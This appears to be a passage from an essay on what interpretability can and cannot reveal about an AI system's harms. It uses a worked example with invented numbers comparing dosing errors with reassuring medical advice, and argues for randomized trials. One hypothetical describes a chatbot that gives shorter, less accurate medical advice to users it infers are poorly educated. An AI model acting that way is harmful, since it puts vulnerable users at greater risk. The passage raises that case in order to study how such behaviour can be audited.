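The model may already contain the knowledge about people that a forecaster lacks. A network trained to predict what users will click can learn a great deal about them, and language models learn from huge amounts of text about how people behave. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions can reveal traits of a user, such as gender or occupation, that a model has inferred from the conversation. If a model also represents how people will respond to its answers, researchers might be able to extract the forecast they need.

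What they could read out depends on what the model had a chance to learn. Write training as a function $T$ that turns a dataset and a random starting point into a finished network:

$$\text{network}=T(\text{data},\text{starting point})$$

The district's records under the 0.4 forecast are identical whether gloomy forecasts discourage pupils or bring them help. Training on those records from the same starting point therefore produces the same network in either case, and any method of reading the network must give the same result. Even a perfect reading would reveal only what the network learned from the records, so the district couldn't use it to find out which effect gloomy forecasts have.

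More varied data can remove this obstacle. If a company has shown people randomly chosen items, its records contain some information about how people respond to different treatment. A network trained on those records may have picked up patterns that no analyst thought to look for. Researchers could read out such a pattern and test it in a new trial. Interpretability would then provide a useful hypothesis about people, though the random variation would have made that hypothesis possible.

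A feed's records also usually leave out what readers believe. A network trained to predict likes and replies may learn to recognise a reader's politics, because this helps predict what she will like, but it can't learn directly from such records which posts change her mind.

A language model may also have learned about the Pygmalion effect from other sources, such as textbooks, and could use it to suggest how pupils will react to a gloomy forecast. The suggestion would add information, but that information comes from what the model has stored about schools and could be wrong or irrelevant to this district. As with simulated social networks, only a comparison with real people could show whether the suggestion is right.

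Reading how a model represents its users is most useful for predicting how it will treat them. Suppose a chatbot infers from someone's spelling that he is poorly educated, and then gives him shorter and less accurate medical advice. Steinhardt wants to be able to check for this kind of behaviour. An auditor who found it would know which users were at risk, but not yet how many of them rely on the chatbot or how many ask a pharmacist before acting on its advice.

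### Closing one route to harm

A developer who has ruled out one harmful mechanism has usually closed only one of several routes to harm, and some of the others may be inside the same model. Shone and Dunlap found that models recall facts through several paths, and that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. Blocking the first path an auditor finds may therefore leave a harmful behaviour in place.

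Other routes run through people. For a chatbot whose users do not affect one another, the expected number of people harmed in a day is

$$H=N\sum_{x}\sum_{y} q(x)\,m(y\mid x)\,h(x,y)$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations, $q(x)$ is the share about question $x$, and $m(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$. The last factor, $h(x,y)$, is the probability that this answer causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. We can learn about $m$ from interpretability, but the other factors describe the public.

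Take a chatbot with 10 million conversations a day and two ways of causing harm. It sometimes gives a wrong dose. It also gives sound, reassuring advice about minor symptoms, and a few people then put off seeing a doctor about something serious. With invented numbers, the harm adds up as follows:

| | Wrong dose | Sound reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about such a question | 10,000 | 100,000 |
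| Share that receive this answer | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the answer causes harm | 10% | 0.01% |
| People harmed per day | 10 | 5 |

If researchers find the mechanism behind the wrong doses and remove every path to it, the number of people harmed falls from 15 to 5. This is a large benefit of interpretability. The other 5 are still harmed by reassuring answers, which involve no fault in the model that anyone could find and remove, because each answer was reasonable given what the user had written.

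The guarantee may also change how people use the chatbot. Suppose the company advertises that the chatbot's medical advice is now free of dosing errors, and three times as many people ask it about their symptoms. The second route then harms 15 people a day, as many as both routes did before the repair. The company's statement about doses would still be true, but to promise that fewer people will be harmed, the company would also have to find out how the public responds to the improved chatbot. It could, for example, release the chatbot first in some randomly chosen regions and compare hospital records there with those elsewhere.
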